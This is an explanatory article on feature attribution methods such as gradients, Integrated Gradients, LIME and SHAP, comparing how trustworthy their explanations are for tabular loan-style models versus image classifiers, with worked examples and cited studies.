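# Why explanations of image models are harder to trust than explanations of tabular models

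## Explaining a single prediction: the methods and the two kinds of data

A machine learning model turns an input into a prediction. For example, one model estimates from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, and another names the object in a photograph. Modern models often contain millions of adjustable numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a given input led to a given output. A post hoc explanation tries to recover the reason afterwards, using a separate method to probe the trained model and explain one prediction. Feature attribution methods do this by giving each part of the input a score for its influence on the prediction.

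Tabular data have rows and columns, and each column has a fixed, named meaning, such as income or age. Analysts usually show the attribution scores for one row as a bar chart. For an image, they draw a heat map (or saliency map), with colours over the pixels to mark high and low scores. The best-known methods work on both kinds of data. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, counted the stars that users of the software site GitHub had given to ten explanation tools. Two general-purpose methods, SHAP and LIME, had the most stars, and both are widely used on tabular data.

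### Seven columns and 50,176 pixels

Suppose a bank has a loan model that uses seven columns: income, existing debt, years in the current job, savings, age, missed payments and the amount requested. The model gives each applicant a score, and the bank lends to those who score above a threshold. An explanation of one decision is seven bars, one for each column, some pointing up and some down.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network to sort colour photographs into 1,000 classes, using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each input photograph is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, or 50,176 pixels in total. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. An explanation of why the network classified a photograph as "Pomeranian" is a heat map over the dog and its surroundings.

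The bar chart seems easier to trust because a loan officer knows what each bar refers to and has some idea which way it ought to point. If she doubts the bar for income, she can change the income and run the model again. Nobody has an expectation about the pixel in row 112, column 80, and changing that pixel alone will usually barely affect the prediction. So a false bar chart would be easier to catch than a false heat map. This doesn't mean that bar charts are false less often, which is harder to establish.

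### What the scores have to add up to

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a definition that fits both tabular and image data. Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as the average applicant or a black image. An attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_d)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$, relative to $x'$. Some methods don't use an explicit baseline. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution more loosely, as any function that takes a model and an input and returns one importance score per feature.

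Wang and colleagues also point out a difficulty in the definition itself. There are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to fix them, so infinitely many lists would fit. Every method therefore adds rules of its own. A common one is completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness rules out some explanations but still leaves infinitely many ways to split the total, whether among the table's seven columns or the image's 150,528 numbers. On this point, the table has no advantage in principle over the image.

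### Scores from gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes by a tiny amount:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to draw saliency maps for ImageNet networks, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010. The paper's reasoning starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight gives its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Since each pixel has three colour values, Simonyan and colleagues scored it by the largest of the three gradients in absolute size, which discards the sign.

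Gradient methods require a model with useful derivatives. Neural networks have them, whether the input is an image or a table. If the loan model is a collection of decision trees, its output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This too comes from linear models, where, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, practitioners regularly debug a prediction by inspecting the product of coefficient and value. For images, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, a map of these products can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however well the network recognises the ball.

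Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the loan score rises with savings up to one unit and stays flat from there on, so that $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. An applicant with savings of 2 scores 1, and an applicant with no savings scores 0. Savings made all the difference, yet at $x = 2$ the curve is flat, the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 as well. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to motivate their own method, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

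$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance, 2, gives savings a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The method satisfies completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere.

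SmoothGrad deals with a different fault, the speckle in gradient maps. It adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value gave the clearest maps. A photograph with that much noise still looks like a photograph. Adding noise works less well on a table, where it would produce impossible values such as 1.3 missed payments.

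Grad-CAM is for image networks only. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and stores the responses as a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps or channels. Grad-CAM takes the grids $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer, weights each one by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

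Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The method grew out of Class Activation Mapping, which, as Wang and colleagues explain, worked only for networks with a particular pooling layer. Grad-CAM produces a small grid, which software then stretches over the photograph. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, the grids measure 6 by 6 when they reach the classifying layers, so a smooth-looking map can be computed from very few numbers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), whose survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the methods into one notation, add that maps of this family do not generally divide the output completely among the pixels. A loan model has no such grid and no counterpart to Grad-CAM.

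### Scores from altered inputs

The remaining methods treat the model as a black box. They change the input, run the model and record the output, so they work on decision trees as well as on neural networks.

Occlusion is the plainest. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. For a region $p$ the score is

$$a_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

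One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". For the loan model, the same procedure means replacing one column at a time with a neutral value.

RISE covers many regions at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, drew masks on a 7 by 7 grid, switching each cell on or off with equal probability, then enlarged and blurred the masks to the size of the image and shifted them by a random number of pixels. With $M$ for the mask and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, a pixel's score is

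$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

Apart from the blurring, this is the average prediction over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a well-known network detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model in the neighbourhood of one input. It was a method for several data types from the start. In the common linear form, LIME generates altered copies of the input, each described by a list $z$ of ones and zeros for the parts that stay and the parts that go, and fits a weighted linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs:

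$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The function $h_x$ turns the ones and zeros back into a real input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ simple. The fitted $\phi_i$ are the scores. For a text, a zero deletes a word. For an image, a zero replaces a superpixel (a patch of similar-looking neighbouring pixels) with an average of its surroundings.

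SHAP comes from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the idea to individual predictions of classifiers in general, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gathered this work and several other methods under the name SHAP. Features enter one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in output at the moment it enters. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of entry:

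$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Computing $v(S)$ for a model that requires a full input is a separate problem.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives each subset with $|z|$ of the $d$ features present the weight $(d-1) / \big[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\big]$. For the seven-column loan model, a subset with one column present or one column missing gets a weight of 1/7, ten times the weight of a subset with three present. The logic is that one learns most about a column by seeing it nearly alone or by removing it while nearly all the others stay.

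The difference between seven columns and 50,176 pixels is clearest when calculating exact Shapley values. Seven columns have only 128 subsets, and a laptop can go through them all. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. They also describe TreeSHAP, a faster method that computes exact values for collections of decision trees, which are common models for tables. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues note that adding the features in just one order takes one run of the network per feature, or 10,000 runs for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and there are far too many orders to try them all. Anyone who applies SHAP to an image therefore has to sample, group the pixels into patches or accept an approximation.

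The table below compares what the methods need. The figure for Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. The figure for SmoothGrad comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. The figures for RISE and LIME are the settings Petsiuk and colleagues used on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Needs from the model | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
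| Gradient, gradient × input | Derivatives | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives | About 50 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | Derivatives and convolutional layers | One backward pass |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per column or patch position |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
| LIME | Outputs only | 1,000 runs |
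| SHAP, exact | Outputs only | Every subset of features: 128 for seven columns |

### One loan worked by hand

Cut the loan model down to three columns and make it linear, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

$$f(x) = 0.02 \times \text{income} - 0.04 \times \text{debt} + 0.10 \times \text{years in job}$$

An applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has been in her job for 5 years. Her score is 0.80 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The baseline is the average applicant, who earns 55, owes 20, has been in the job for 4 years and scores 0.70.

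| Column | Applicant | Average | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Debt | 10 | 20 | −0.04 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Years in job | 5 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The gradient returns the weights for every applicant. SmoothGrad does too, because it averages identical gradients. SHAP returns each feature's weight times its difference from the average. Replacing the average income with hers changes the score by 0.02 × (40 − 55) = −0.30, whether or not her debt and years have already been substituted, so all six orders of substitution give the same result. Integrated Gradients multiplies the same difference by a gradient that stays at 0.02 along the whole path, so it also gives −0.30, as does occlusion with the average as the neutral value. The last column of the table sums to 0.20, the difference between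 her score and the average score.

The methods rank the columns differently. By the gradient, years in the job matter most and income least. By gradient times input, income comes first. By SHAP, debt comes first, and income lowers her score although its weight is positive, because she earns less than average. None of these rankings is wrong, because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a column changed a little. SHAP measures contribution, which is how much each value added to or subtracted from her score relative to the average. An applicant needs sensitivity to learn what to improve and contribution to learn why she got her score. Gradient times input also measures contribution, but relative to an applicant with no income, no debt and no time in the job.

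*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction with an even smaller example. Two investments produce a capital of $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$ after ten years. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. The paper calls these two quantities "local" and "global" attribution. Sensitivity and contribution are clearer names, because "global" elsewhere in the field refers to explanations of a whole model.

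When RISE is run on the three columns, with the average replacing each hidden value, it scores income 0.65, debt 1.00 and years 0.85. The order matches SHAP's, but these scores are average outputs, all positive, and their sum has no meaning. LIME can return either contributions or weights, and a bar chart labelled "LIME" doesn't show which. It returns the contributions if it is fitted without a penalty to ones and zeros that switch between her values and the average ones. If it is fitted to the column values themselves, it returns the weights, and Salih and colleagues read its coefficients this way, as the effect of a one-unit change.

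Sensitivity also depends on units. If income is measured in dollars, its gradient shrinks to 0.00002, while its contribution stays at −0.30. Pixels all share one scale, so their gradients can be compared with one another. In this one respect, the raw gradient is easier to read on an image than on a table that mixes dollars and years.

When a model is not linear, contribution methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that takes two features and outputs the smaller value, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley values are one half each, because whichever feature is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result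 "somewhat subjective".

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an explanation describes what the model actually does, not how well it describes the world. Salih and colleagues trained four models to pick out people who had had a heart attack, using the same ten variables for 1,500 people, and ranked the variables with SHAP. Body mass index came last for the decision tree and for logistic regression, seventh for a support vector machine and third for a gradient-boosting model, though the four were about equally accurate. This disagreement does not show that SHAP failed, because models can reach the same accuracy by using the variables differently, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Showing that SHAP failed would require an independent test of what each model relied on.

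Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A heat map that highlights the road would look wrong to a person even though it is faithful. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour methods whose maps match their expectations. It is also possible to dismiss a faithful map because it looks wrong. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle in gradient maps, which their method removes, may accurately reflect how the network decides.

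Stability, or robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the method's random seed changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey give one strict version for changes to the input, which requires a constant $L$ such that the scores for two inputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. The gradient of the linear loan model meets this condition because it is the same for everyone. Smilkov and colleagues tested the gradient of an image network by moving a photograph in steps along a short line to a copy that no person could tell from the original. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely.

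## What counts as a feature: columns, pixels and image regions

A score for one pixel is hard to use, even when it is stable, because a single pixel means little. The income column in the loan table means the same thing in every row and makes sense without the other six columns. A loan officer can also picture the same applicant earning 5,000 dollars more. The pixel in row 112, column 80 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next. Its light grey means nothing without the pixels around it, and nobody can picture how the scene would differ if that pixel alone were darker.

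*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives a hypothetical example in which raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. A person learns almost nothing about the classifier from this, because the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*). Sokol and Flach (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that someone has to translate pixels into units that people understand, while the columns of a table are often understandable as they are.

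### Averages over a whole data set

A column means the same thing in every row, so an analyst can combine the explanations of many predictions to describe the whole model. For *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained a model on 79 features of 14,407 people in the United States to predict their risk of death over 20 years. The average size of a column's SHAP values across everyone shows how much the column matters overall. Plotting each person's value as a separate dot also shows that several medical tests matter little on average but sharply raise the predicted risk of a few people with extreme results. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more when it appeared early in life.

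Lundberg and colleagues also used column scores to trace a data error they had planted. Their model used 2,185 columns to predict how long hospital procedures would take, and partway through the data they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided that error among the columns, the "room 6" column's share clearly changed when the swap occurred.

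The average score of the pixel in row 112, column 80 over 1,000 photographs doesn't measure the importance of any one thing, because the pixel falls on an ear in some photographs and on sky or pavement in others. Averaging the whole heat maps would mostly show that photographers put their subjects near the middle.

### The place without the property

Suppose a network recognises a red-winged blackbird, and the heat map highlights the wing. The network may have responded to the red patch, the outline of the wing or the texture of the feathers, and all three could produce the same map. A table of bird measurements would have separate columns for wing colour and wing length, so a bar chart would show the importance of each. With the photograph, someone has to repaint the wing and run the network again to test whether the colour mattered.

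The missing information also affects what people notice. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heat maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines much more often, while those without maps more often mentioned colour and background. The study suggests that maps may lead people to underweight important attributes that aren't highlighted. This is a problem when the network relies on colour, and it is one reason for using concepts such as "red" or "striped" in explanations.

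Bar charts have a milder version of this limit. One score per column merges the column's own effect with effects it has only in combination with other columns, such as the effect of high blood pressure at a young age. Lundberg and colleagues separate these effects by computing a score for every pair of columns. Their 79 columns form 3,081 pairs, each with a name, compared with about 1.26 billion unnamed pairs for the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph.

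### Regions that the explainer chooses

The usual solution is to group the pixels. Mucsányi and colleagues list square patches, superpixels, the outlines of whole objects and attributes such as "furry" as possible features. LIME normally uses superpixels. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in position and colour. It then moves each centre to the middle of its pixels and repeats both steps until the regions stop changing. A photograph then has 50 or 100 features, some of which look like an ear or a piece of grass.

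The algorithm that divides an image into superpixels uses only the picture and takes no account of the network. Mucsányi and colleagues write that superpixels reduce the number of features without sacrificing soundness, but this is true only if the boundaries happen to match what the network responds to. Sokol and Flach add that the regions may not correspond to anything a person would find meaningful.

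In scanned documents, the stability of an explanation can depend heavily on how the page is divided into regions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a network that sorts scans into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and budgets. They changed only the method of dividing the page, keeping the network and LIME's other settings fixed. They then repeated each explanation with new random copies and compared the rankings of the regions, where a correlation of 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, 0.79 with SLIC, 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software, and 0.98 with a plain grid of four by four squares.

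Telnoff and colleagues explain the gap partly by how well the regions fit the layout of a document, but the number of regions seems to matter at least as much. The plain grid isn't fitted to the text, but it has only 16 squares and gave the most repeatable ranking. When the team combined the text boxes with a fine 30-by-10 grid, the correlation fell to 0.62, below SLIC's.

Fit matters more for finding a spurious feature, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Many scans in this collection carry an identification code that reveals the document type. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and in 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC, the code reached the top five regions in only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other 10 its average rank was about 39, so an analyst who looked only at the top few superpixels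 would have missed it. The comparison assumes that the text-box ranking was right for these 15 documents, which the experiment did not check one by one. Earlier work by Larson and colleagues makes this assumption plausible, since several networks lost substantial accuracy when the codes were obscured.

On photographs, too, the choice of regions can matter more than the choice of method. Pihlgren and Främling tested over 300 combinations of regions, sampling schemes and scoring formulas on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An explanation scored higher if hiding its top-scored pixels changed the prediction quickly and hiding its bottom-scored ones changed it slowly. With thousands of random copies per photograph, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and RISE all scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent. The regions, and the way of spreading a region's score over its pixels, made a significant difference. A study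 that compares the standard versions of LIME and RISE may therefore be measuring the effect of using superpixels in one and a blurred grid in the other.

### What LIME's scores converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, worked out which scores LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. LIME hides each patch with probability one half. If all copies count equally, the score of patch $j$ settles at

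$$\phi_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

where $z_j = 1$ means that the patch is visible. Since it is visible half the time, the overall average lies midway between the average output with the patch and the average output without it. The score is therefore the difference between the two:

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

RISE's score is the first of these two averages, so the two methods would rank the patches identically if they used the same patches and hiding colour.

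For a linear model with pixel weights $\lambda_u$, pixel values $x_u$ and replacement values $\bar{x}_u$, the score is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

This is the calculation from the loan example, weight times difference from the baseline, added up over a patch. The result can be misleading under LIME's default setting, which replaces each patch with its own average colour. If the model weights all pixels in a patch equally, the differences cancel and the patch scores zero, however large the weights are.

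For smooth nonlinear models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's scores resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch, but the resemblance weakens as networks grow. They listed the five highest-scoring patches under each method and divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, compared with about 0.05 by chance.

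The paper's other test case shows how segmentation affects a score. A detector outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise, and the hiding colour is black. If the whole shape lies inside one patch, that patch scores 1 and all others score 0, as they should. If the shape crosses $p$ patches, the detector outputs 1 only when all $p$ are visible. Given that one of these patches is visible, the detector outputs 1 with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. If that patch is hidden, the detector always outputs 0. Each of the $p$ patches therefore scores $1/2^{p-1}$. (The paper's text gives roughly $1/2^p$, but its formula leads to $1/2^{p-1}$.) The Shapley values are $1/p$ each, because the patches play identical roles and their scores must sum to 1.

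| Patches the shape crosses | LIME score of each | LIME total | Shapley value of each | Shapley total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 |

Every row uses the same detector and picture, and only the division into patches differs. With finer patches, LIME assigns less importance to the same shape, while SHAP divides a fixed total into smaller shares. This may be one reason the identification codes disappeared. If a network needs the whole code and SLIC splits it over four patches, LIME gives each patch a score of only 1/8.

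Tabular LIME has similar formulas but no superpixel step. It usually cuts each numerical column into ranges, such as incomes from 35,000 to 45,000 dollars, and tests whether it matters that the applicant falls into her range. The same ranges can serve for every applicant, whereas a set of superpixels belongs to one photograph. But the image version avoids one source of noise in the explanation, as Sokol and Flach explain. Once the patches and the hiding colour are fixed, each list of ones and zeros produces exactly one altered image. In the table, a zero for income can mean any income outside the range, so LIME has to draw one at random.

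### Whole patches against single pixels

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) compares pixels with superpixels on six image collections. The method takes a finished heat map, keeps every pixel that scores above a threshold and resets the rest to a neutral value. The threshold is chosen on separate calibration images so that the network should keep its predicted class in 95 per cent of cases. In the superpixel version, a whole patch stays if enough of its pixels pass the threshold. Explanations that keep a smaller region are more informative.

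The table gives results for two of their five explainers on three collections. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP from gradients, and FastSHAP is a second network trained to estimate Shapley values directly.

| Explainer and collection | Pixels: image kept | Pixels: class unchanged | Superpixels: image kept | Superpixels: class unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, Animals 10 | 95% | 91% | 68% | 95% |
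| GradientSHAP, Imagenette | 80% | 90% | 64% | 97% |
| GradientSHAP, Dogs and Cats | 88% | 79% | 49% | 95% |
| FastSHAP, Animals 10 | 30% | 87% | 24% | 93% |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 37% | 85% | 37% | 96% |
| FastSHAP, Dogs and Cats | 19% | 89% | 36% | 95% |

Superpixels usually gave a region that was no larger than the one from individual pixels and came closer to the 95 per cent target. For FastSHAP on Dogs and Cats, however, the pixel version kept about half as much of the image as the superpixel version, although it missed the target by six points. A likely reason for such misses is that the method's guarantee assumes that a sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when more are added, but a network can change its prediction when that happens.

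These results favour superpixels for cutting a compact region out of a heat map. They don't show that superpixels are better units for computing the scores, because the gradient methods had already scored every pixel separately. Part of the advantage may also arise because the network has to classify scattered dots in the pixel version but connected pieces of a photograph in the superpixel version.

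### Counting the subsets

Grouping pixels also reduces the computation SHAP needs, but not enough to make an exact calculation practical. Every additional feature doubles the number of subsets. The loan table's seven columns have $2^7 = 128$ subsets, while 20 columns would have $2^{20}$, about a million, which would take 17 minutes at 1,000 model runs a second. Fifty superpixels have $2^{50}$ subsets, about $10^{15}$, which would take about 36,000 years at the same rate. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixel positions, and the number of subsets of those positions has 15,105 digits.

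By this count, the 79 columns of the mortality data would also have too many subsets to enumerate, about $6 \times 10^{23}$. TreeSHAP avoids listing them by using the structure of the model. A tree ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately. In a tree of depth 4, the path to any leaf tests at most four columns, and the others don't affect whether an input reaches that leaf. TreeSHAP can therefore keep a running tally of subsets as it moves down the tree.

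Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. The mortality model had 6,765 trees of depth 4 or less, each with at most 16 leaves, so the formula gives at most about 1.7 million steps. The number of columns does not appear in the formula. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) presents a faster exact algorithm that runs in linear time.

"Exact" here means free of sampling error. TreeSHAP offers two definitions of what the model would output without a column, and Sarpong and Commey note that they give different scores whenever columns are correlated. The speed also comes from the structure of the trees, so explaining a neural network trained on the same 79 columns would be no faster. But trees suit tables well, and Lundberg and colleagues found boosted trees more accurate than neural networks on all three of their medical data sets, though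 they consider deep networks more appropriate for image recognition. Explanations of tabular models can therefore often be exact, while black-box explanations of image models almost always rely on samples.

If LIME uses $n$ equally weighted copies of the image and the outputs scatter by $s$ around the fitted line, each patch's score has a standard error of about $2s/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 copies and a scatter of 0.3, the error is 0.019. If 60 patches contributed equally to a change of 0.9 in the output, each would score 0.015, which is less than the error. A patch with a score of 0.3 would stand out every time LIME was run, but the order of the weaker patches would be largely random. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

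Pihlgren and Främling measured the effect on photographs cut into about 49 patches, either grid squares or superpixels. LIME's formula scored an average of 6.8 per cent across both kinds of patch with 50 random copies, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. With 50 copies, the regression estimates about 50 numbers, one for each patch plus a constant, from only 50 data points, so it also fits the noise.

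Theory is little help in choosing the number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, with enough copies, LIME's scores come close to their limit with high probability. But the number that guarantees this grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ controls how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original. For 60 patches and the default $\nu = 0.25$, this factor exceeds $10^{40}$. Yet on a handwritten digit, five runs with the default 1,000 copies each came close to the predicted scores. The bound is evidently far too pessimistic, so in practice one has to repeat the explanation and see how much it changes.

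### Tables that resemble images, and images that resemble tables

Large tables lose some of the advantages of small ones. The hospital table with 2,185 columns included free-text notes, with each word counted separately. Every column still has a fixed meaning, so its score can be averaged over patients. But a chart with 2,185 bars is too long to read, and the score of one common word may tell a reader little more than the score of a pixel. A table of gene activity can have 20,000 columns. A researcher can look up each gene and average its score over patients, but genes act in groups, so it is hard to picture one gene's activity changing while all the others stay the same.

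Categories can cause trouble in small tables because software often turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, which is called one-hot encoding. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation may credit a patient's low cancer risk to both columns, although they record the same fact. Adding the scores of the related columns fixes this.

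Numerical columns also depend on the analyst's choices. Hwang and colleagues did not change a trained income model, but replaced each person's age with the median of an age band before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and the size of its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37. When they merged White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category, the score for race could drop almost to zero. A lender could use such choices to hide discrimination. The analyst chooses the bands much as LIME's software chooses the superpixels. The table's advantage is that an auditor can ask for the bands and judge whether they are reasonable.

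Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar. They tested LIME on a small decision tree that predicted the copyist of a 12th-century Bible from a ten-column table describing the handwriting. They knew the tree's rules, so they could check LIME's explanation against them. With the original columns, LIME gave the top ranks to all the columns that the rules used. When they overwrote three randomly chosen columns with a meaningless value, LIME got the direction of some effects wrong, yet its own measure of fit, $R^2$, rose from 0.13 to 0.39. This detailed check covers only one prediction, but it shows that a bad choice of features can make an explanation misleading even with ten columns, and that the measure of fit may not reveal the problem.

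In some images, however, positions do have a fixed meaning. Brain-imaging researchers routinely warp each scan onto a standard template, so that the same coordinates fall in roughly the same part of the brain for every patient. An analyst can then average the score for the hippocampus over 1,000 patients, just as they would average the score for income over 1,000 applicants. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) does something similar for face recognition. It projects the occlusion map of each photograph onto one neutral, front-facing face and pools the projected maps into a single map for the whole model. Such a map could show that a model relies on the eyes across thousands of people, but not whether the eyes' colour, shape or spacing matters.

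## What it means to remove a feature

Most methods depend on what the model would output without one of its features, whether the features are columns or patches. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 methods that work this way. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they then measure and how they turn the measurements into scores. Removal is the difficult step because most models need a value for every input. A loan model with seven inputs cannot run on six, and a convolutional network cannot run on an image with missing pixels. The software has to replace the removed feature with something, and the score depends on the replacement.

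### Replacements for a column

Suppose the feature to remove is one loan applicant's income. Software can fill in the average income of all applicants. It can also pick other applicants at random, fill in their incomes one after another and average the outputs. Or it can pick only from applicants who resemble her in the columns that remain. Let $S$ be the columns that stay, $\bar S$ the columns that go and $X$ a random row of the data. The three options are

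$$v_{\text{mean}}(S) = f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Each definition leads to its own Shapley values. Researchers call the values from random picks marginal or interventional, and the values from matched picks conditional or observational.

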